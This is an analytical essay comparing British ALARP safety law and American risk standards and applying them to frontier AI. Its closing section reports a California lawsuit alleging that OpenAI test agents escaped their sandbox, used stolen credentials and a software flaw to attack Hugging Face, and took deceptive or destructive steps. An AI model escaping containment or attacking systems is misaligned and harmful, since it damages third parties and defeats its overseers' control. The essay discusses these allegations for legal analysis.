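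Public feeling can lead regulators to control a low risk more strictly than they normally would. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities for the young. Officials acknowledged that the historic risk of death was low and that they normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants, but the public wanted a very high standard of care.

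### How large a disproportion is gross

The courts have never put a number on gross disproportion, and HSE has not produced a formula for it. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the value of its benefit. For risks to the public, the multiple is two if the risk is low and ten if it is high. Inspectors of chemical sites used similar rules of thumb, with a factor that rose from one towards ten as the risk approached the unacceptable band. HSE admitted that it did not know how fast the factor should rise.

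Under the factor of three for workers, the owner of the metal press must still fit the interlock but not the robot feeder. An employer could refuse a safeguard for workers that cost five times its benefit, but the operator of a plant that seriously endangered its neighbours would have to fit one at that ratio.

Low factors are somewhat hard to reconcile with Edwards. If a safeguard costs $2 for every dollar of harm it prevents, few people would call the risk "insignificant" beside the cost. The Irish energy regulator is stricter. According to UKOPA, it treats a factor of two as the minimum and expects a robust justification for any factor below ten. UKOPA recommends ten for British pipelines unless an operator has already set its own value.

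### A worked example

UKOPA's guide gives a worked example of two sections of pipeline, using fictional figures. Somebody digging nearby could hit the pipe and cause an explosion. The operator could reduce this risk by patrolling the route more often, covering the pipe with protective slabs or replacing it with thicker pipe.

For the suburban section, the calculation for slabs goes as follows:

1. Without slabs, the operator expects 0.000441 casualties a year.
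2. With slabs, it expects 0.0000768. They therefore prevent 0.000364 casualties a year, or about one every 2,700 years.
3. The operator needs 100 metres of slabs at £1,250 a metre, which comes to £125,000. Spread over 40 years, that is £3,125 a year.
4. Dividing £3,125 by 0.000364 gives a cost of about £8.6 million for each casualty prevented.
5. UKOPA values preventing a death at £2.5 million. The cost is therefore 3.4 times the benefit.

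Since 3.4 is well below ten, the operator cannot claim that the risk is already ALARP. The same steps give these results for all four options:

| Measure | Cost per year | Casualties prevented per year | Cost per casualty prevented | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban: two patrols a week | £2,700 | 0.000264 | £10.2 million | 4.1 |
| Suburban: slabs | £3,125 | 0.000364 | £8.6 million | 3.4 |
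| Rural: slabs | £9,375 | 0.000370 | £25.4 million | 10.1 |
| Rural: thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | £62.3 million | 24.9 |

UKOPA rejects the thicker pipe as grossly disproportionate and calls the rural slabs borderline. It lets the suburban operator choose patrols, slabs or both, but slabs are the better choice on the figures. Slabs cost £425 a year more than patrols and prevent another 0.0001 casualties, so the extra spending is only 1.7 times the extra benefit.

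### The price of a prevented death

HSE says its figure for preventing a death represents what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk, not what a person's life is worth or what a court would award for its loss. This is its reply to the many people who object to putting a price on life at all. In 2001 HSE used a value of £1 million, which means an average person would pay about £10 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000. If 100,000 people each did so, they would spend £1 million and could expect to prevent one death. HSE doubled the value for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

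This reply answers the charge that regulators are valuing particular people, but it leaves open who should decide. A pipeline's neighbours bear the risk, while its operator does the calculation and saves money if it decides against a safeguard. The gross disproportion test partly compensates by weighting the calculation in the neighbours' favour. An employer that refuses to do the calculation still puts an implied, hidden price on safety whenever it stops buying safeguards.

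### False precision

UKOPA calculated its £2.5 million by raising HSE's 2001 figure in line with retail prices. But HSE was using about £1.65 million in 2008, up 65 percent from 2001, while retail prices had risen by roughly a quarter. If UKOPA had started from the 2008 figure, its value today would be somewhat above £3 million. The ratio for the rural slabs would then fall from 10.1 to about 8, and the operator would have to lay them.

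Another correction has the opposite effect. UKOPA divides the cost of the slabs evenly over 40 years, whereas HSE discounts later benefits at an effective 1.5 percent a year. Discounting matters because the operator pays for the slabs at the start but gets the benefit gradually. With UKOPA's original £2.5 million, HSE's rate raises the ratio to between 13 and 14, so the operator could refuse to install them. Both corrections are defensible, but neither reduces the largest uncertainty, which is how often anyone will hit the pipe.

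HSE asks companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes, especially if they use the calculation to reject a safeguard. UKOPA similarly tells the operator to check that its assumptions err on the side of safety before it rejects the rural slabs. A company that cannot estimate the benefit well enough cannot use that uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. These precautions help only if the company knows which assumptions to question. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) quote a Bank of England review of the 2008 financial crisis. The review found that sophisticated mathematics had ended up "providing false assurance" that bankers could ignore other warning signs.

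The calculation is more reliable when someone can count the failures. Di Francesco and colleagues tested a machine-learning model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, it classed two of 64 cracked welds as sound. The researchers combined such error rates with the costs of repairs and failures to compare the model with a human inspector, whom they assumed to be perfect. Using the model and the inspector together was cheapest if all the defects were small gas pores and more than 82 percent of the welds were sound. Their method picks the option with the lowest expected cost and gives no extra weight to safety, so it is closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis than to the test in Edwards.

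### Removing safeguards and raising the standard

A company can also use the calculation to justify dropping a safeguard it already has, a tactic known as "reverse ALARP". Suppose the suburban slabs crack when the pipeline has only ten years of use left. New slabs would still cost £125,000, but the operator would have to spread that over ten years, so the ratio would rise from 3.4 to nearly 14. The calculation alone would justify leaving the pipe unprotected, even though people nearby would be in as much danger as before the first slabs were laid.

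Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does not let cost-benefit analysis undermine existing standards and good practice, or serve as the only argument in a decision about whether risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This protects people from companies that skew the calculation in their own interest. It also makes a safeguard hard to remove once it has become good practice, even if it was never worth much.

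The British nuclear industry has complained about this second effect. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a taskforce the Prime Minister commissioned, describes ALARP as sometimes acting like a ratchet, requiring ever-lower risk for negligible benefit. It blames regulators for treating good practice as compulsory and companies for not defending their own judgements. For example, when the nuclear regulator revised its radiation targets in 2006, it lowered them to reflect the falling doses the industry had achieved, which made good performance the new minimum.

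The review also criticises the regulator's target for people living near a nuclear site, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The regulator calculated it by dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year by an estimated 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The objection to the level of the target is fair, but weighing cost differently would not change that level.

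The taskforce also proposes replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, taking account of the level of risk. The law firm Burges Salmon traces the idea to *Baker*, the case about noise in knitting factories, in which Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The term does not appear in the Act. But the change could weaken protection considerably. If "proportionate" meant that a safeguard could cost no more than its benefit, none of the four measures in the pipeline example would be compulsory. The taskforce's wording does not set that limit, and a court could still require more where the risk is high.

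The Prime Minister accepted the review's recommendations in principle in November 2025, and the government published nine principles on applying ALARP and a related environmental test, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) reports that ministers then accepted all 47 recommendations in a March 2026 plan. By the end of September, only ten had progressed significantly, and some promised clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late, according to Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). American regulators have proposed going further by dropping a principle that has kept radiation exposure low for 50 years, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026).

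## Who must prove that enough was done

The mine owner in *Edwards* had to prove its own defence, and in 1974 Parliament applied the same rule to criminal trials. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, it is "for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The next year, an MP asked the government to move the burden back to prosecutors. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that employers would already have worked out what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975).

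Section 40 places a legal burden on the defendant, who has to persuade the court that it is more likely than not that they could not reasonably have done more. An evidential burden would only require the defendant to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecutor would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 70 percent chance that an employer could reasonably have done more. Section 40 requires the jury to convict, whereas the usual criminal rule would require it to acquit, because a 30 percent chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt.

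### Whether the rule is fair

When David Davies, who ran a plant hire firm, was tried over a subcontractor's death, the judge told the jury that Davies had to prove he could not reasonably have done more. Davies had told the subcontractor to go home, then shouted for another worker to bring a digger down to the workshop. The driver reversed with a poor view behind him and crushed the subcontractor against a truck. Davies argued that his shouted instructions and the digger's flashing lights should have been warning enough. The jury convicted him, and he had to pay a £15,000 fine and about £22,500 in costs, according to the law firm CMS's account of the case, *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*.

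Davies appealed on the ground that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. Lower courts had disagreed about this. In *R v Davies* (2002) the appeal judges accepted that a jury could convict someone under section 40 despite having a reasonable doubt, and that the state had to justify this. They thought it could, because Davies had chosen to run a business in a regulated field and knew better than anyone what precautions he had taken. The prosecutor still had to prove that he owed a duty and had exposed someone to a risk, which was "not a formality", as quoted in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, an online case summary. Nobody could go to prison for the offence.

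The judges also worried that if employers had only an evidential burden, trials would shift to arguing about what the inspector thought the employer should have done. In a complicated case, the employer might be the only party with the relevant expertise, and prosecutors might be unable to prove their case. CMS notes that the court was thinking particularly of "state of the art technology".

The point about prison stopped being true in 2008, when Parliament introduced sentences of up to two years, but the House of Lords still approved *Davies* later that year in *R v Chargot*. Lord Hope compared employers to market traders accused of selling counterfeit goods, who can reasonably be expected to check what they sell. He contrasted them with a person carrying drugs, who may not know what is in the bag. The New Zealand blog post *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes the passage and calls his approach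 "direct – almost casual".

A nursing home company and one of its directors renewed the challenge to the reverse burden after a resident died from burns in a scalding bath. Their lawyers argued that a person facing prison should get the benefit of any doubt. They said that inspectors now have ample powers to investigate, that both sides routinely call experts, and that prosecutors can prove dangerous driving without a reverse burden. In *R v AH Ltd & Anor* (2021), the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, mainly because the Lords' approval of *Davies* bound it, so the objections went largely unanswered. The driving comparison is probably the weakest objection, since police can usually reconstruct a crash without the driver's help, while an inspector may need the company's own engineers to explain a new process.

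### What the prosecutor must show first

*Chargot* made it much easier for prosecutors to prove their part of the case. In January 2003 Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck up a ramp when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established exactly why the truck overturned. CMS's *R v Chargot* reports that they did find that Riley was not wearing a seat belt, and that his employer and the main contractor had provided no training or helmets and had not assessed the risks. A court fined the employer £75,000, the main contractor £100,000 and a director of both companies £75,000.

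The companies argued that the prosecutor had to identify what they had done wrong, since they could not otherwise defend themselves. The Lords disagreed. The Act requires employers to achieve a result, that people are not exposed to risk, and the prosecutor need only prove that the employer did not achieve it. Where someone has been injured at work, Lord Hope said, "the facts will speak for themselves". The employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In 2010 Australia's High Court quashed the convictions in *Kirk*, accepting much the same argument the Lords had rejected.

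In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), the Court of Appeal applied *Chargot* to the 2006 death of a nine-year-old boy. He had reached through a gap beside a pair of electric gates and pressed the exit button on the back of the pillar, and the opening gates crushed him. Fitters commonly put the button there, and no standard prohibited it. The company that had installed the electrical parts was charged with exposing the public to risk, but the trial judge dismissed the charge because he thought the danger was not foreseeable. The Court of Appeal reversed him. It held that the prosecutor did not have to prove that the company could have foreseen the danger, or even that it had caused the death. It was enough that a child could reach the button from outside. The company could still raise its section 40 defence when the trial resumed.

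The Lords did set limits. The Act does not cover "trivial or fanciful" risks, and Lord Hope cited a headmaster who was convicted after a pupil fell from an ordinary playground step. Judges had overturned his conviction. Lord Hope also said that if nobody has been hurt, the prosecutor would have to identify the particular risk and prove how the employer had breached its duty, according to Safety and Health Practitioner's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008). The reverse burden therefore helps prosecutors most after an accident, and it would give less help to a regulator prosecuting an AI developer over a dangerous model that had not yet harmed anyone.

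### The Australian alternative

Australian ministers chose the opposite rule for the model law that replaced their separate state Acts. The Workplace Relations Ministers' Council agreed, in its *WRMC Response to Recommendations of the National Review into Model OHS Laws*, that the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt and that the law should contain no separate defences. The prosecution therefore has to prove that the business failed to do something reasonably practicable. A lawyer quoted by the trade news site Fully Loaded called the change a win for New South Wales and Queensland.

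Australia's safety standard itself is close to Britain's. Safe Work Australia's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2022) explains that a business must consider how likely and how serious the harm is, what it knows or should know, and what safeguards exist before it considers cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The drafters did put an evidential burden on defendants in some minor offences, such as refusing to answer an inspector's questions without a reasonable excuse, reasoning that only the defendant can provide evidence of the excuse. The judges in *Davies* had used similar reasoning to justify a much heavier burden on the central question of safety.

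Australia's ministers combined the ordinary burden, under which the prosecution must prove its case, with heavy penalties, including possible prison terms for recklessly endangering someone. This is easier to defend than Britain's current law, under which defendants must prove they did enough and can be imprisoned if they fail. American frontier AI laws such as SB 53 rely on civil penalties, so a reverse burden there would raise fewer objections of this kind.

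### The European challenge

The European Commission complained to Britain about the British standard in 1997 and sued in 2005. A 1989 directive makes employers responsible for keeping workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work", without mentioning what is reasonably practicable. It allows governments to limit an employer's responsibility for unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control, and for exceptional events whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided. The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) gives both sides' arguments.

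The Commission argued that an employer remains responsible for the consequences of any harmful event at work, apart from the exceptions in the directive, which it read narrowly. It did not claim that a workplace must be free of all risk. Britain excused employers in many more cases, because they could avoid liability by proving that a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate. The Commission thought this contradicted the principle in the directive's preamble that workers' safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". It added that Britain and Ireland had asked to include the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" during the drafting, and the other governments had refused.

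Britain replied that the directive required employers to provide a safe workplace but left each country to decide what should happen to them after an accident. Under British law an employer was automatically guilty unless it proved a narrow defence, and judges applying it ignored the employer's financial position. Britain thought criminal penalties were a better deterrent than damages, which insurers usually pay. It also pointed to its low number of workplace accidents. As a fallback, it argued that its defence covered exactly the same situations as the directive's exceptions. That is hard to accept, since a workshop owner's refusal to buy a robot feeder because of its price is not an unforeseeable event.

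The Court dismissed the action, and it dealt with the complaint in two parts:

- **Liability after an accident.** The directive creates a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability. Governments therefore do not have to make employers liable for accidents that were not their fault. The refusal to include the British phrase did not prove otherwise, because its supporters had proposed it to deal with the way common-law courts read statutes literally.
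- **The extent of the duty itself.** The Commission called the duty absolute, but it conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk and could decide that some risks were too small to act on. The Court found that the Commission had never explained clearly what the duty did require, and so had not shown that Britain required less.

The outcome of the second part depended on the burden of proof. The Commission had to prove the infringement and could not rely on any presumption. If Britain had been required to prove that its law complied, it might well have lost on the same evidence.

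The judges therefore did not rule that "reasonably practicable" satisfies the directive. They left open whether an employer may weigh cost against safety at all, and whether the British defence matches the directive's exceptions. The Health and Safety Executive overstated the decision in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), which said the Court had "upheld" the phrase. McDonald warned in *Being reasonable* that the matter might not be over. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had supported dismissing the case but had doubts about clauses that excuse employers on more than technical grounds.

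### Notices and safety cases

Inspectors do most enforcement in Britain without a trial. An inspector who believes that an employer is breaking the law can issue an improvement notice, which orders the employer to fix the problem by a deadline at least 21 days away. If an activity involves a risk of serious injury, the inspector can issue a prohibition notice and stop it at once. Ignoring either notice is a crime. An employer can appeal to a tribunal. The appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force, so the employer bears any financial loss from the delay while the tribunal decides.

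These notices still depend on an inspector spotting the danger. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections superficial and recommended a different system. Under regulations made in 1992, each operator had to write a safety case identifying the hazards that could cause a major accident and showing how it controlled them. A new installation could not operate until HSE had accepted its safety case, and existing platforms had until November 1995 to obtain acceptance.

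Under this system, an operator may not run a platform unless it can explain why the platform is safe. HSE does not have to prove that the platform is dangerous. Even after HSE accepts the safety case, the operator can be prosecuted if it could reasonably have done more. The operator must also follow the procedures in its safety case. SB 53 similarly requires AI developers to follow their own frameworks, but they do not need a regulator to accept those frameworks first.

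Requiring permission in advance also avoids most of the fairness problem in *Davies*. A regulator that withholds permission does not convict anyone, so the presumption of innocence does not apply. The operator still loses money while it waits, and HSE needs enough engineers to assess a document written by people who know the platform much better than HSE does.

### How the burden changes the order of strictness

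The wording of a standard and the burden of proof can pull in opposite directions:

| Standard | Who must prove what | If the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP, reverse burden (Britain) | Prosecutor proves a material risk; employer proves that doing more was not reasonably practicable | Employer loses on practicability |
| ALARP, ordinary burden (Australia) | Prosecutor proves that the business could reasonably have done more | Prosecutor loses |
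| Feasibility standard, ordinary criminal burden | Prosecutor proves that a better safeguard was feasible | Prosecutor loses |
| Absolute duty, ordinary criminal burden | Prosecutor proves that the required result was not achieved | Prosecutor loses |
| Safety case accepted in advance | Operator satisfies the regulator before starting | Operator may not start |

Suppose the metal press has only its fixed barrier and is so unusual that nobody outside the workshop knows whether an interlock would work on it. Under ALARP with a reverse burden, the inspector shows that a hand can still reach the moving tool. The owner must then prove that an interlock would not work or would cost far too much, and an owner who has never looked into it will lose. A feasibility standard is nominally stricter because it does not weigh cost against benefit. But if the inspector must prove beyond reasonable doubt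 that an interlock would work on this press, the owner may well be acquitted.

The reverse burden loses its advantage when the breach is obvious. The brake on the postman's bicycle had plainly broken. His employer had no defence under the absolute duty but would have had one under ALARP, whoever had the burden of proof.

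## How American law decides which risks are unreasonable

American law has no general equivalent of ALARP. Judges and legislators use several tests, which differ mainly in when a company or regulator may consider cost. A court interpreting "unreasonable risk" or "adequate protection" in a frontier AI law would probably start from how earlier judges read those words.

### The negligence formula

In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and the barge sank. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save it, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the day before. The barge's owner sued, and the defendants replied that the owner had been careless too.

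The case reached the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand made the owner's duty depend on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

Suppose an attendant costs $15 a day and lowers the chance of the barge sinking that day by one in 1,000. If the barge and cargo are worth $25,000, the attendant prevents an expected loss of $25 a day, so the owner must hire one. If attendants charged $30, the owner would not have to. Under ALARP, with a gross disproportion factor of three, the owner would have to pay up to $75 a day.

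Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, because crews were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss. Hand used no figures, and in a 1949 case, *Moisan v. Loftus*, he conceded that judges can seldom measure any of these quantities. Judges usually just tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

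### When a whole industry is careless

A company may argue that it took the same precautions as the rest of its industry. Hand had rejected that argument in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have let its crew hear the storm warnings in time to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide which precautions are required.

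Custom still matters as evidence, and the ruling is slightly less radical than its reputation. Hand observed that some tugs carried radios, so the owners had no settled custom to rely on.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the case to AI developers. They argue that because American courts look at reasonable practice and not just common practice, voluntary standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, could carry legal weight even if no statute requires them. This is plausible, but a plaintiff would have more trouble with an AI safeguard whose effectiveness experts still dispute than with a radio, which was cheap and plainly worked.

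### Benzene, cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

Congress used stricter language for toxic substances at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 tells the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million in air to one. The agency had not shown how much danger remained at ten parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

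The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices who voted against the limit, relied on another part of the Act, which describes standards as necessary for "safe" employment. He wrote that safe does not mean risk-free, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA must therefore show that a significant risk probably exists before it regulates. As a rough guide, Stevens said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer by drinking chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour.

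Stevens did not require mathematical certainty from OSHA and let it make cautious assumptions. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the ruling would still leave workers exposed whenever scientists could not yet measure a danger. OSHA then estimated the risk and adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it does not have to justify the cost of reducing it. *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Cotton Dust case, concerned OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung, when inhaled. By one estimate, about one in twelve current and retired cotton mill workers had the most disabling form of the disease. Textile companies argued that OSHA had to show that the limit's health benefits were worth the cost, which the agency put at more than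 $650 million.

The Court refused by five votes to three. It held that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection is achievable. Cost matters only if a rule would threaten the industry's long-term profitability, so a rule can be feasible even if it bankrupts one struggling mill.

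This standard requires the robot feeder on the metal press, but under the Benzene ruling the inspector must first show that the danger remaining after the interlock is significant. That might be impossible for a press with a very low accident rate.

### Deciding what is safe before counting the cost

In the summer of 1987, the federal appeals court in Washington decided two cases about when a regulator may consider cost. One concerned vinyl chloride, a gas that plastics factories use and that causes liver cancer. At the time, the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous pollutants to a level with "an ample margin of safety". The EPA had withdrawn a proposal for stricter limits, largely because of the cost and the available technology. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the agency had to ban emissions altogether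 because nobody knew of a harmless dose.

In *NRDC v. EPA* (1987), the judges rejected both positions and told the agency to proceed in two steps:

1. Decide what level of emissions is safe, looking only at health. As in the Benzene case, "safe" means an acceptable risk and not zero.
2. Set the limit at or below that level to provide the margin, because scientists may have underestimated the danger. Here the agency may consider cost and technology.

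The EPA applied this procedure to benzene emissions in 1989. It normally treated a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person as the highest acceptable level, then tried to bring as many people as possible below one in a million. A lifetime risk of one in 10,000, spread over 70 years, is about one in 700,000 a year. The British tolerability limit for the public is about 70 times higher, at one in 10,000 a year. However, the British limit covers death from any cause at a site, while the EPA's figure covers only cancer from one kind of source. In 1990 Congress rewrote this part of the Act so that the EPA first sets standards based on the best technology in use and examines the remaining risk later.

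The other case was about nuclear power. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that it would order safety improvements at existing plants only if they increased safety substantially and were worth their cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public regardless of cost.

The court largely agreed in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). It held that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection is or makes plants provide it, but may consider cost when it requires more. The judges threw out the rule because its wording did not clearly separate the two situations. The Commission issued a clearer version, which the same court upheld in 1989.

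Adequate protection therefore works somewhat like a tolerability limit, but the Commission has never expressed it as a number. It decides what protection is adequate as it writes rules and grants licences. A court can stop the Commission from openly relying on cost in that decision, but would find it much harder to detect that the Commission had kept the required level of protection low because a higher one would be expensive.

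### Asbestos and the two meanings of "unreasonable risk"

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict chemicals that presented an "unreasonable risk", using the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. After ten years of work, the agency banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court in New Orleans set aside most of the ban. The judges held that the EPA had to consider each less burdensome alternative, such as warning labels or limits on use, and show why it would not be enough. They also objected to the cost. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would prevent about three deaths at $43 million to $76 million each. They remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people over 13 years as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would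 save.

The EPA had estimated benefits only up to the year 2000, although asbestos can cause cancer decades after exposure. It asked the court to consider lives saved after 2000 as well, though it had not estimated how many there would be. The judges replied that unmeasured benefits may decide a close case but cannot outweigh a large measured cost.

The ban on asbestos pipe might not have survived under ALARP either. Even ten times the value HSE placed on preventing a cancer death in 2001 would not justify spending $43 million to prevent one. The greater obstacle for the EPA was having to analyse every alternative and defend the results in court. In Britain, the company would have had the burden of proof.

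The agency made little use of this power for the next 25 years. In 2016, Congress amended the law with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough to eliminate that risk, and it can consider cost only when choosing among restrictions. Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" requirement. In 2024, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still being imported.

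The Toxic Substances Control Act has always used the phrase "unreasonable risk", but the meaning changed in 2016. Before then, the EPA had to weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. The Act now forbids the agency to consider costs when it makes that decision. If legislators used the phrase in an AI law without mentioning cost, a judge would have to choose between the two meanings.

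### How the American tests compare with ALARP

| Test | When cost counts | Where the duty stops |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Always | The next precaution costs more than the harm it prevents |
| Toxic substances at work | Only if the industry could not bear it | The remaining risk is not significant, or nothing more is feasible |
| Hazardous air pollutants, 1987 ruling | When setting the margin, not the safe level | The agency's limit, at or below the safe level |
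| Nuclear plants | Only beyond adequate protection | Further improvements are too small or not worth their cost |
| Chemicals before 2016 | Always | The risk is reasonable in view of the cost of reducing it |
| Chemicals since 2016 | Only in choosing restrictions | The risk itself is no longer unreasonable |
| British ALARP | Always, weighted towards safety | The next safeguard costs grossly more than it is worth |

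The nuclear rule has nearly the same structure as HSE's, with a minimum that applies regardless of cost and a comparison of costs and benefits for improvements beyond it. But the American regulator must show that an improvement is worth its cost before ordering it, and the comparison gives no extra weight to safety. British operators have to make improvements without waiting for an order.

Cotton mills had a stricter duty than ALARP would have imposed, because OSHA could require a safeguard at any cost the industry could survive. That test works in an established industry with many similar firms. It would be awkward for frontier AI, where a few companies are spending enormous sums, because a court would have to decide what such an industry can afford.

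### California's suit against OpenAI

No American court has yet decided how much care a frontier developer owes the public when it tests a dangerous model. A case California filed in November 2026 could lead to such a ruling.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code for other developers. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach its servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and some 700 joined the attack, which lasted two and a half days (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). OpenAI has said it found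 out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and gives these reasons:

- OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks, and that they often took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task.
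- It deliberately left out safeguards during testing that it builds into its released models.
- It used a testing environment with flaws that the agents could exploit, and did not supervise them properly.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In Hand's terms, these allegations mostly concern the probability of harm. The missed signs may be the most damaging if Bonta can prove them, because they also concern the burden of precautions. Investigating a warning costs far less than building a test environment that no model can escape.

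Bonta, however, is suing under California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law rather than for negligence. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about street gangs, California's Supreme Court said that whether an interference is unreasonable depends mainly on whether the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct. This test is closer to a benefit-risk test than to ALARP. OpenAI could point to the value of its research, and Bonta could reply that the company would have lost little of that value by supervising its tests properly.

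What a company knew also matters here. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case brought by California counties and cities, an appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous there. This probably explains why Bonta emphasises what OpenAI knew about its models, not just what it should have known.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Judges disagree about how to define "unfair", and some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. The ban on fraudulent practices requires no such weighing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. If he proves that these statements were likely to mislead people, he can win on that point without establishing how safe the tests should have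 been. Headwaters Wire reports a related allegation that OpenAI did not run the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. This resembles the breach that SB 53 penalises, though the heading of the complaint does not cite that law.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each entity would owe only $200,000, but counting every misled customer could produce a far larger sum. The order could matter more than the money, because to end the nuisance a judge would have to decide which safeguards OpenAI needs, in effect writing a safety standard for one company. Bonta called the law "simple" at a press conference and said that nobody should build or test dangerous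 things without "proper safeguards", but he did not specify which safeguards are proper (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. His first point resembles the tug owners' argument about radios, and *The T. J. Hooper* suggests it would not be a sufficient defence alone. It would be stronger if OpenAI could show that no laboratory knows how to prevent such escapes, because a court cannot easily fault a company for omitting a precaution that does not exist. Bonta could still question OpenAI's decision to run the tests.

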